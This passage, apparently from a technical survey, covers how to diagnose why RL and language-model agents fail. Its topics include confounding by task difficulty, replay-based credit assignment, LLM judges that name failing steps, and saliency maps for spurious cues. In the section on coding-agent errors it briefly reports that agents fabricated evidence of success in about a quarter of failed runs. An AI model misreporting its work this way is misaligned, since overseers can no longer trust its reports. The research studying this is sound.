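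Here the analyst needs fresh rollouts from the fixed policy, started from states the policy did not choose. For example, the robot could start every episode at the same distance from the door, facing a blank wall in some episodes and an open corridor in others. If it succeeds equally often in both cases, the wall isn't causing the failures.

An old log is similarly limited after retraining, because a robot that no longer follows lamps will enter different corridors, where the log may contain few episodes. Measuring the retrained robot's success rate requires rollouts from that robot.

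### Testing many candidate cues

A search may test hundreds of features, and testing 200 irrelevant ones, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, produces ten false findings on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers two common corrections for this and applies them to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false finding. It sorts the 200 p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199, and so on, and accepts findings until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/200, and accepts the k smallest. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0007, and the rest are much larger.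 Holm's method accepts only the first, while Benjamini–Hochberg accepts all three. Benjamini–Hochberg, the looser method, suits a search in which every candidate will be tested experimentally later.

Both methods need p-values that account for dependence. Permutation can handle dependence and multiple testing together. After each shuffle of the levels, the analyst calculates the gap for all 200 features, divides each by its standard error and keeps the largest. A gap in the original data, divided by its standard error, counts as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima, provided the levels are interchangeable when no feature matters. *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging* applies the same idea to brain recordings, using random time shifts instead of shuffled levels.

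The count of 200 should include features the analyst tried and dropped. If a person or a language model proposes a cue after reading the log, the test needs levels that neither has seen, not just held-out episodes from familiar levels. Otherwise, the pattern that suggested the cue would also count as evidence for it.

### Task difficulty and the length of a run

Even with correct standard errors, a feature can predict failure merely because it is common on hard tasks. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025) studied three coding agents, which combine a language model with software for editing and running code. They found that the agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones, and suggested stopping long runs early to save computation. But a hard bug could cause both the longer run and the failure.

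Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, examined this with 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on the same 500 tasks, all real bugs in open-source Python projects. They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes and found that the failures were longer for every agent, by 14.0% to 111.9%. Every agent also took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved.

They then compared runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, and the relation reversed. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 tasks, or 63% (p = 1.9 × 10⁻⁹). The paper's text describes the successful runs as 10.0% longer, but by its figures they were 11.1% longer, and the failed runs were 10.0% shorter.

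This doesn't show that longer runs help. Each agent ran only once per task, so the successful and failed runs on a task came from different agents, and the stronger agents may take more steps. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge that agent identity confounds this comparison.

An invented example shows how both patterns can arise when length has no effect. A careful agent and a hasty one each make 100 attempts at easy tasks and 100 at hard ones. Within each row of the table, every run has the same length, whether it succeeds or fails.

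| Agent | Tasks | Steps per run | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Easy | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| Careful | Hard | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Hasty | Easy | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Hasty | Hard | 50 | 20 | 80 |

The careful agent's failures average 55.0 steps and its successes 40.7. The hasty agent's failures average 40.0 steps and its successes 27.5. Failures are longer for each agent because a larger share of them come from hard tasks. Within each difficulty level, however, failures are shorter, because a larger share of them come from the hasty agent. Failures average 22.0 steps and successes 26.0 on easy tasks, compared with 53.8 and 57.1 on hard tasks.

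The tiny p-value in the real data doesn't remove this problem, because it is also calculated as if the 416 tasks were independent. The same 19 agents produced all the differences, so a few strong agents that happen to take many steps could shift the result on hundreds of tasks at once.

Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the structure of a run is a better signal than its length. For example, agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.68. But they compared 19 agents, 12 of which use one of just two software frameworks. A better language model could also make an agent both read more code before editing and solve more bugs. They find that the language model is the main influence on both behaviour and success.

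### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

Comparing matched runs by the same agent on the same task removes both confounders, because difficulty and ability are the same in every run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accelerate Bench*, with three runs by each of five agents on each of 32 tasks. The agents had to make scientific programs run faster. Liu and colleagues chose four features of the trajectories in advance and tested whether each predicted the share of running time saved.

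One feature was whether the agent's record linked changes in more than one layer of a program, such as its code and its build settings. Before adjustment, 39.6% of the runs with this feature produced a correct program at least 1.25 times as fast, compared with 26.9% of the rest. In the matched comparison, runs with the feature saved 5.6 percentage points more running time, but the 95% interval ran from −3.4 to 14.7. The intervals for the other three features also included zero.

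This estimate isn't good evidence that the feature has no effect, because a gain of 10 points would also fit the data. Matching removes confounding but discards much of the data. The feature varied between runs in only 69 of the 160 combinations of agent and task, and the others couldn't contribute to the estimate.

Much larger logs make up for some of this loss. In *Four Takeaways from 413K Agent Traces*, Li and Gonzalez (2026) used a public collection with many attempts at each coding task. When they paired failed and successful runs from one part of the collection regardless of task, the failed run contained more commands in 70% of pairs. The figure fell to 53% when both runs were attempts at the same task. They don't name the model that produced the runs, so the same-task comparison removes differences in model ability only if one model produced them all.

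They tested more than 30 features and kept six. One of the strongest results concerned early edits to three or more files. When only one run in a same-task pair made such edits, it was the failed run 63.7% of the time. Their first analysis, of 2,000 trajectories, had been misleading. In that analysis, a long initial stretch of reasoning seemed to predict failure in 59.5% of pairs, but this fell to 51.0% with 77,169 trajectories. The figure for early commands unrelated to testing rose from 48.8% to 57.5%.

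Counting pairs overstates the evidence because four successes and four failures on one task make 16 pairs from only eight runs. Li and Gonzalez report that failed runs devoted less of their early activity to testing in 56.3% of 12,286 pairs, which came from at most 3,381 tasks. If each task counted as one pair, the standard error would be about 0.9 percentage points, so this result would still be clear, though weaker findings might not be. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares agents that operate graphical interfaces on the same tasks, and clusters its intervals by task to account for this dependence.

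Run length can also distort a matched comparison, because a longer run gives any pattern more chances to appear. If a pattern has a 2% chance of occurring at each step, it will appear in 55% of 40-step runs and 87% of 100-step runs. Li and Gonzalez use this to explain why failed runs more often contained apparently good habits, such as viewing a file before editing it. Their six successful features use only the first 30% of each run, but that is still 12 steps of a 40-step run and 30 steps of a 100-step run. Counting patterns within the same number of steps in every run, such as the first ten, would avoid the problem.

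Like group-relative advantages, matched runs can't reveal the effect of a cue that stays fixed within a level, such as the lamp's position. When a feature does vary, the comparison still may not show whether it caused the failure. For example, if the robot's wheel slips at step 3 and sends it into the wrong corridor, the run will probably be longer and more likely to fail, but ending it sooner would not have delivered the parcel.

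## Locating the steps and training episodes behind an outcome

Credit assignment means working out which earlier steps produced a later outcome. An analyst can use it to decide where in a run to look for cues. For example, suppose the parcel robot turns towards a misplaced lamp at step 12 and fails at step 100. A search that only uses features from the end of the run would find walls and long detours, but not the lamp.

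### Testing a step by replay

The most direct test is to go back to a step, change the action, continue the run and see whether the outcome changes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, build their definition of a decisive error on this idea. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replacing the action at step t with a correct one, and keeping everything before it, gives a new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The error at step t is decisive if

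Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0.

If several steps pass, they choose the earliest.

Many agents act partly at random, so a single continuation is weak evidence of an action's effect. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) runs several continuations after the corrected action and compares them with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same step and then continues. Suppose the robot delivers the parcel in eight of ten continuations after a correct turn at step 12, and in two of ten after its original turn. The correction raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. At step 80, the robot has too little time left to reach the door, so it fails with either action and the difference is zero.

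The placebo matters because a second attempt often succeeds even without a useful diagnosis. Canale and Soulis took failed runs from a simulated back office, picked a step at random and replayed the agent's own action. The agent went on to succeed in 27.7% of continuations. Without a placebo, a useless diagnosis would appear to have caused those successes.

Replay can also miss both errors in a run when each is enough to cause failure. Suppose the robot picks up the wrong parcel at step 3 and then turns towards the lamp at step 12. If an analyst corrects only step 3, the robot carries the right parcel to the lamp, and if the analyst corrects only step 12, it brings the wrong parcel to the door. Both replays still fail, so the test identifies neither error as a cause.

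The answer depends on who acts after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume in their definition that the later actions also become correct, so correcting step 3 also fixes the turn at step 12, and step 3 passes. If the robot continues by itself, as in ReplayRCA, neither step passes.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles interacting steps with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over every possible order of corrections. If the outcome improves only when two steps are both corrected, the second correction gets all the credit in either order, so each step averages half. The steps also get half each if correcting either one alone is enough. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs the results of the separate replays as well as the shares.

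All of this requires restoring the environment exactly, which is easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with 24 saved states of a tool-use benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states at a low rate of tool failure and in 20 at a higher rate. The snapshots had omitted the random number generator's position, and saving it removed every divergence. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking outcomes would not have caught the problem.

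### Where the chance of success falls

Advantages offer a way to score every step without knowing the correct action, since a large negative one marks a step that hurt the agent's prospects. Training algorithms usually estimate them with a value network, but Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured them by restarting the agent. They define V(hₜ) as the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from history hₜ with its remaining steps. The loss at step t is

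Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ),

which in a deterministic environment is the advantage with its sign reversed. Over a failed run the losses add up to V(h₀), the agent's chance of success at the start. If the robot's chance is 0.20 until step 11, 0.02 after step 12 and zero at the end, the turn at step 12 accounts for 0.18 of the 0.20, or 90% of the loss.

Shen and colleagues measured these curves for 47 failed attempts by a coding agent to fix real bugs, with an average of 331 continuations per attempt. A single drop accounted for at least half of the decline in success rate in 17 attempts, while the decline was gradual in the other 30. The largest drop typically came early, 28% of the way through the run, and usually while the agent was only reading. In one run, a file search at step 6 drew the agent's attention to the wrong class, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 continuations to none.

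The exact step is hard to identify even with this much effort. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it identified the right step only 28% of the time. They found it more reliable to look for the point of no return, which they define as the earliest step from which the upper confidence limit on the chance of success stays below 15%.

A more serious problem with using advantages to find cues is that they can miss a cue the robot always follows. If the robot follows the lamp every time, its chance of success in a displaced-lamp level is zero from the first step, so the wrong turn at step 12 can't lower it. Shen and colleagues set such tasks aside, and only 21 of their 150 tasks had the mixture of successes and failures that the method needs. A replay with a corrected action could still find the turn, because it compares the robot's result with what was possible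 rather than with what the robot usually achieves.

### Estimating importance from many episodes

Replay is expensive, so several methods learn from a large set of episodes which steps matter. RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2019) introduced, trains a network g to predict an episode's return from the steps so far. It then replaces the delayed reward with the changes in that prediction:

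r′ₜ = g(hₜ) − g(hₜ₋₁).

RUDDER gives a step that raises the predicted return from 0.3 to 0.8 an immediate reward of 0.5. Agents learned much faster with these rewards in artificial tasks with delayed rewards. Adding RUDDER to PPO also improved scores in Atari games, most clearly in those where rewards come late.

Faster learning is only indirect evidence that credit is assigned to the right steps. The prediction changes when the network receives evidence of the outcome, which may be long after the mistake. If g has learned to associate lamps with doors, it will reward the robot for approaching a displaced lamp and penalize a later step, where the wall comes into view. The value network in the earlier example made the same error.

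EDGE (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) also predicts the final reward from recorded episodes, but its model gives each time step a weight that people can read. StateMask (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) instead interacts with the environment to train a second network, which can replace the agent's action with a random one at any step. The network learns to do this as often as possible without changing the return, and the steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones.

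Cheng and colleagues tested the result by randomising the agent's actions at the steps each method ranked highest. This changed the return more for StateMask's steps than for EDGE's. It is a better test than prediction accuracy because it intervenes on the agent. However, the agent can take the right action at a critical step for the wrong reason. In an ordinary level, the turn towards the lamp is also the turn towards the door, so a random action there would reduce the return just as much for a robot that looks for the door.

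### Language models that name the failing step

For language-model agents, asking another model to read the transcript and identify the mistake requires even fewer resources. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test this method on 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Some failures came from systems that an algorithm assembled for each task, with logs of at most ten steps. The rest came from one hand-crafted system, with logs of up to 130 steps.

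Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. Although the definition describes replaying a run, the experts made their judgments by reading the logs.

In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, showing GPT-4o the whole log was the best method for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going through the log one step at a time was best for naming the step, but its accuracy was 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

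Other methods published in 2025 already did much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAFFLES identified the correct step in 51.6% of cases on the generated systems, and A2P did so in 29.3% on the hand-crafted system. The best results of 2026 are only about four points higher. In Bakish and colleagues' own method, one model turns the log into a graph showing which earlier steps each step relied on, and another traces the error backwards through the graph. *FALAT* (2026) also searches along dependencies between steps. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to rank the steps from a language model's internal activations.

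| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-crafted system | Step, hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Whole log, GPT-4o | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| A2P (2025) | 65.4% | 47.5% | 58.6% | 29.3% |
| RAFFLES (2025) | – | 51.6% | – | 22.4% |
| *FALAT* | 68.0% | 46.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
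| Bakish and colleagues | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | – | 45.4% | – | 33.3% |

The judges in the GPT-4o rows did not see the correct answer to the task. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% for the agent and 50.0% for the step across both parts of the benchmark combined.

Much of the progress comes from stronger models and better formatting. Given only the raw log, Claude Opus 5 found the step in 46.4% of the generated systems. Two weaker models found it in about 20%, but reached 45% and 48% when Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps taken by the same agent.

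Scores on such benchmarks can also reflect how their makers produced the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied failures in simulated customer service. On three sets of runs, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of the agents in these runs had given up, and by convention the point where they stopped was labeled as the failure step. When they checked 596 failures by replay, Naagarajan and Streif found that only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. On failures with such an action, always choosing the last step did little better than chance.

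Errors that researchers insert on purpose leave other traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one dataset, ALFAgent, the agent's written reasoning stops after the inserted error, so picking the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. The audit also found giveaways in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark with inserted errors. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on its single-agent runs as nearly saturated, but a judge could score well there by relying on a spurious cue.

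Shen and colleagues compared the answers of four frontier models, acting as judges, with their measured curves of the agent's chance of success. The judges named 162 steps in the failed runs, but the chance of success did not fall at 107 of them, and only seven answers matched the largest drop. Two of the judges also found a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. Shen and colleagues then estimated the benefit of abandoning a run and restarting the task with the remaining steps. Expected success would have risen from 0.44 to 0.57 if the agent had restarted as soon as a fresh start was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing. Restarting at the steps the judges named would have lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08.

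These results slightly understate judges' ability, because an agent can make a real mistake without any drop in V if it would nearly always make that mistake from that point. ReplayRCA gives judges credit for finding such mistakes. It asked 13 models to choose one step and one replacement action in each of 62 failed runs. The choices of the highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points over the placebo, but no difference between any two models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

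Small differences in diagnosis had large effects. In one run, most models rewrote an email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five out of five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo. Another model changed a refund one step earlier, and the agent then failed all five continuations, though it had succeeded in three with its original action. Models that agreed more with the others about which step to change were only somewhat better at repairing the run, with a rank correlation of 0.43.

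A repair that works may also come well after the original error. If someone turns the robot round halfway down the wrong corridor, it may still arrive in time, but the lamp that misled it is no longer in view. Someone looking for cues should therefore test earlier steps even after finding a successful repair.

### How errors spread in coding agents

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, give the most detailed account of how long a mistake precedes its symptoms. They studied seven language models in three software frameworks on command-line tasks. Annotators marked three points in each of 1,184 failed runs, which had a median length of 27 steps. At the median, the agent made the decisive error at about step 7, the run became unrecoverable at about step 12, and the first sign of trouble appeared at about step 16.

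In one run, an agent tried to move into a project folder at step 2. The command failed but printed nothing, and the agent took the empty output as a sign of success. By step 6 it had committed to building a website in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository. An analyst who started from that message would study version control and miss the agent's mistake at step 2.

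In 30.7% of the decisive errors, the largest group, the agent acted on an unverified assumption. In another 14.9%, it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. Altogether, Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of the errors to misuse of available information and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Some of the false assumptions could come from spurious cues. For example, an agent could have learned that silence after a command means the command succeeded, because it usually does. But an agent can also make a wrong assumption once, by chance, without having learned such a rule.

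The end of a failed run can be especially misleading about the cause of the failure. In 24% of failures, the agent noticed that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong problem, and these runs accounted for 39% of all steps taken after recovery became impossible. In 26% of failures, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. A search over final steps would therefore find many failed repairs and false reports that did not cause the failure.

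Errors alone do not distinguish failed runs from successful ones, because 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Successful agents were more likely to react to an error signal (92%, compared with 37% for failed agents). Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the count for failed runs stops when recovery becomes impossible, which leaves those agents less time to react.

Two people annotated every failed run, starting from a language model's draft, and agreed well with each other. They didn't replay the runs, so "unrecoverable" means only that they saw no later recovery. The early timing of the errors fits Shen and colleagues' measured curves, which is reassuring. But agreement on where most errors fall doesn't validate the label on any particular run, as the judges' poor match with those curves shows.

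### Which training episodes taught the behaviour

After locating a step, an investigator can look for the training data that led the agent to act that way. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, do this for agents trained on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Their method turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, groups similar trajectories into clusters and retrains the agent once for each cluster, leaving that cluster out. To explain an action in a given state, it finds the clusters whose removal changes that action most. If there are several, it picks the one whose removal changes the overall dataset least.

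In a reproducibility study, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) rebuilt most of the experiments from scratch. They partly confirmed that trajectories in a cluster share high-level patterns, and that an agent's decision can depend on trajectories far from its current state. They could not support the claim that people correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision, because the original experiment was too limited.

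Retraining also changes some actions by chance, so an analyst should first retrain several times on the full data to see how often this happens. A harder problem arises when many clusters contain the same cue. Replay has the same problem when two errors are each enough to cause the outcome, but here there can be hundreds of such causes. The lamp stands over the door in 475 of the robot's 500 levels, so the robot can still learn the cue after any one cluster is removed. Its action doesn't change, and the method doesn't identify any cluster as a cause.

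Retraining a large language model for every cluster would cost too much. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, instead score each episode during PPO training by the update it would produce. Every episode has a gradient, which gives the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to increase the training loss. A second gradient comes from a validation set of good worked solutions. The score of episode z is

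score(z) = ∇L_PPO(z) · ∇L_val.

If the score is positive, learning from the episode should also reduce the loss on the validation set. The method discards episodes with negative scores and gives more weight to higher-scoring ones. It beat standard PPO on exact-match accuracy in all 15 combinations of five language models and three sets of reasoning problems, by 3.2 to 12.6 percentage points.

Whether such a score can expose a spurious cue depends on the validation set. Suppose the robot's policy has only two weights, one for heading to lamps and one for heading to door frames. An ordinary training episode has gradient (−1, −0.5), so learning from it would increase both weights. If the lamp is over the door in the validation levels too, their gradient might be (−1, −1), and the episode would score 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If the lamps are displaced in the validation levels, a larger lamp weight does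 harm, so their gradient might be (1, −1), and the same episode would score −1 + 0.5 = −0.5.

The filter would keep the episode in one case and discard it in the other. Shu and colleagues report that their filter catches episodes that reach a correct answer by unfaithful reasoning, and a validation set of sound solutions is a sensible reference for catching them. As with held-out levels, the filter can detect reliance on the lamp only if someone deliberately includes displaced lamps. The score also applies only to the next update, so it does not measure what an episode contributed to the finished policy.

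### From a step to a feature

Suppose a robot turns left at step 12, and replaying the run with a right turn shows that this choice decided the outcome. The camera image at that step might show a lamp, a red carpet and a wide corridor, all on the left. The replay cannot show which of these prompted the left turn, because the robot sees the same image at step 12 in both runs. It also cannot rule out a habit of turning left after 12 steps.

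Training episodes leave the same ambiguity. If the most influential ones all show lamps over doors, they may also have the same carpet, corridor width or route length. To find out which feature the robot responded to, an analyst has to examine the observation at step 12 and then change one feature at a time, for example by removing the lamp but keeping the carpet.

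## Using attribution maps to propose cues

An attribution map gives each part of an observation a score, meant to show how much that part influenced the policy's output. On the parcel robot's camera image from step 12, the map might be bright over the lamp and dark over the carpet and the corridor. The lamp would then be a candidate cue, even if the analyst hadn't thought of it beforehand. Most work on agents uses saliency maps, which are attribution maps drawn over an image.

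### Gradients and blurred patches

The maps that take the least compute use gradients. For each pixel, they show how quickly an output, such as the robot's score for turning left, would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. But a gradient describes only tiny changes. Suppose the score for turning left is min(1, 2b), where b is the lamp's brightness from 0 to 1. At full brightness, dimming the lamp slightly doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero, even though switching the lamp off would lower the score from 1 to 0.

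Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, add that gradients can favour changes with no physical meaning, which lead to unrealistic images. Their method instead blurs a small patch of the frame and measures how much the output changes. The frame with a blurred patch around position (i, j) is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j),

where Iₜ is the frame at time t and A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of it. The mask M is strongest at (i, j) and fades to zero around it, so the blurred copy replaces the original only near that point. The score for the patch is

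S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π_u(I₁:ₜ) − π_u(I′₁:ₜ)‖².

Here I₁:ₜ is the sequence of frames so far, and I′₁:ₜ is the same sequence with the patch blurred in the last frame. The function π_u gives the logits, the network's outputs for each action before it converts them into probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues calculated the score at every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 × 80 image, which takes 256 blurred versions of each frame.

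If blurring the lamp changes the robot's logits for left and right from (3, 1) to (1, 2), the score is ½(4 + 1) = 2.5, and the probability of turning left falls from 88% to 27%. A change from (3, 1) to (5, 3) has a higher score, ½(4 + 4) = 4, but leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the difference between the logits. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps looked sharper, but a bright patch in such a map may have no effect on what the agent does.

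### Policy maps, value maps and memory

The same method works for the value network, with the squared change in predicted value replacing the change in logits. The two maps can differ because choosing actions and predicting return may require different information, though Garcin and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether they do. In a straight corridor, the robot's only sensible action is to drive on, so a distant door may barely affect the policy but strongly affect the predicted value. In Greydanus and colleagues' Space Invaders agent, the policy map brightened over an alien when the agent began to aim at it, and the value map brightened there later, when the shot was about to earn points.

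A timer could be bright on a value map without affecting any action. A cue that appears only on the value map is therefore a weaker candidate than one that also appears on the policy map.

A map of one frame also leaves out what the agent remembers. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied had a memory, but the formula blurs only the latest frame and leaves anything the network stored earlier intact. In Pong, the map was bright over the agent's paddle and dark over the ball as the agent prepared its winning shot. Greydanus and colleagues took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to its predictable opponent. However, an agent that could beat any opponent might produce the same map if it remembered the ball's earlier position.

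They also tried to map the memory by shrinking its values by 1% and measuring how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle, but they acknowledge that the policy may be more sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Maps of the parcel robot's final steps would miss the lamp it passed at step 12.

### The hint-pixel experiment

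The best early evidence that attribution maps can expose a spurious cue comes from an experiment that planted one. Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate a strong agent in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. For some networks, these pixels encoded the strong agent's most probable action, so a network could copy that action without using the rest of the screen. The pixels had random values for the control networks.

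All the networks scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell by watching them play which ones could use the hint pixels. The attribution maps differed clearly between the two kinds of network in all three games, with the hint pixels bright for the networks that could use them.

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two networks playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them, and asked which network had the more robust strategy.

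| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control network | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Network with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7% of the students also identified the hint pixels as the main information the second network used. A quarter of the students still chose the wrong network. The maps probably helped, but every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second viewing.

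Hint pixels are also an unusually easy cue to find. They stay in one place, away from everything else in the game, and blurring them destroys the information they carry. A lamp directly above a door is harder to find, because a blurred patch that covers the lamp may also cover part of the door.

### What researchers have claimed from maps

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers were using saliency maps for agents. It found 46 claims that relied on the maps, in 11 of the 90 papers surveyed. All 46 treated the bright areas as the agent's focus, and 40 also proposed explanations for the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Some claims were too vague to test, such as one that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

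One of the three tested claims was that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions in the maze. The researchers placed an extra pellet next to a path from training, and the agent kept to its usual route without collecting it.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own, using versions of Breakout and Amidar that let them edit the state of the game. The first concerned a well-known Breakout strategy in which agents open a tunnel through a wall of bricks and bounce the ball behind the wall. Maps are often bright at the tunnel, which suggests the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when all the bricks are shifted sideways. Instead, it became dimmer when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the map's original pattern.

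This is good evidence that the network did not respond to tunnels in general. But Atrey and colleagues measured the brightness of the map, not where the ball went, so the agent might still have hit the ball into the relocated tunnel.

In Amidar, the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as bright on the attribution map as the player's figure, like the scoreboard in Sonic. Atrey and colleagues tried freezing the score, counting it down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps and replacing it with random numbers. The agent's reward fell by different amounts, but the score stayed about as bright on the map.

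They rightly conclude that the map does not determine the behaviour. But changing the score did change how the agent played, so the map had pointed to something the agent depended on. It did not show how much harm each change would do.

The last claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, which seemed brighter on the maps than distant ones. With maps made by hiding whole objects, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relation between distance and brightness. In the blur-based maps in their appendix, all five enemies were slightly brighter when closer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and brightness ranging from −0.32 to −0.19. When the researchers intervened to move the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Most of the pattern therefore came from something that accompanied closeness during play rather than from closeness itself.

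Atrey and colleagues recommend using attribution maps to explore rather than to explain. Such exploration helped Greydanus and colleagues study their weaker agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps were bright over corridors the agent had already cleared of dots and dark over the ghosts. This led them to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero, not a penalty, when a ghost caught it. The cleared corridors might also be a spurious cue, created by the agent's own route, but Greydanus and colleagues did not test whether the agent used them to steer.

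### From "highlighted" to "relied upon"

When an attribution map highlights a lamp, it shows only that changing the pixels around the lamp changed the network's output. An analyst has to make three more assumptions to conclude that the robot relies on a spurious cue.

The lamp itself may have caused the change, but the patch may also include the top of the door, or the network may be reacting to the blur, since it never saw half-blurred images in training. The map can also be misaligned with the objects in the image. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (Pham and Cangelosi, 2025) describes this displacement as a limitation of current methods for agents that use images.

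The analyst also has to assume that the change in output affects the robot's behaviour, which it might not, as in the example with logits (5, 3). Finally, the lamp has to be an unreliable indicator of where the door is. A map of a level where the lamp is over the door can't show this, because a useful landmark would be just as bright on it.

Concluding that the robot ignores whatever is dark on the map is equally risky. Suppose it turns left whenever it sees either a lamp or a door frame on the left. If both are there, blurring either one changes nothing because the other is still visible. Both are therefore dark on the map, even though the robot would follow the lamp if it were moved. Blurring both together would reveal that at least one matters, but an analyst would have to think of trying that pair.

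### Explaining reward instead of actions

*Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that maps explaining only the choice of action reveal more about the neural network than the agent, and can highlight irrelevant features when different outputs lead to the same reward. For example, the colour of the carpet might decide whether the robot passes a pillar on the left or the right. An action map would highlight the carpet even if both routes were equally good, whereas a map that explained reward would not, because hiding the carpet wouldn't change the return.

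Reward maps help show what the robot needs to succeed, but they can hide spurious cues. The web-index tag in Yang and colleagues' experiment caused many pointless searches but barely changed accuracy, so it would be bright on an action map and nearly dark on a reward map. Reward maps can also make a spurious cue look useful, since hiding the lamp might lower the return in levels where it is over the door. An analyst searching for cues should therefore start with action maps, then use reward maps to judge which cues affect the return in the levels being studied.

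Value maps can't replace reward maps, because they explain the return that the network predicts, not the return the agent gets.

### Clustering many maps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, use a different kind of map, which divides the network's output among the pixels. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the output. Each neuron passes its relevance R to the neurons that contributed to it, in proportion to their contributions:

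Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j in the next layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. The pixel scores therefore add up to the original output.

In Atari's Video Pinball, these maps were bright over high-scoring targets and dark over the flippers. Lapuschkin and colleagues then watched the matching games and saw that the agent never used the flippers. Instead, it nudged the table to pass the ball back and forth over a target, gently enough to avoid a penalty. This is a loophole in the game but not a spurious cue, since the nudging does earn the points. Counting the agent's actions would probably have revealed this behavior too.

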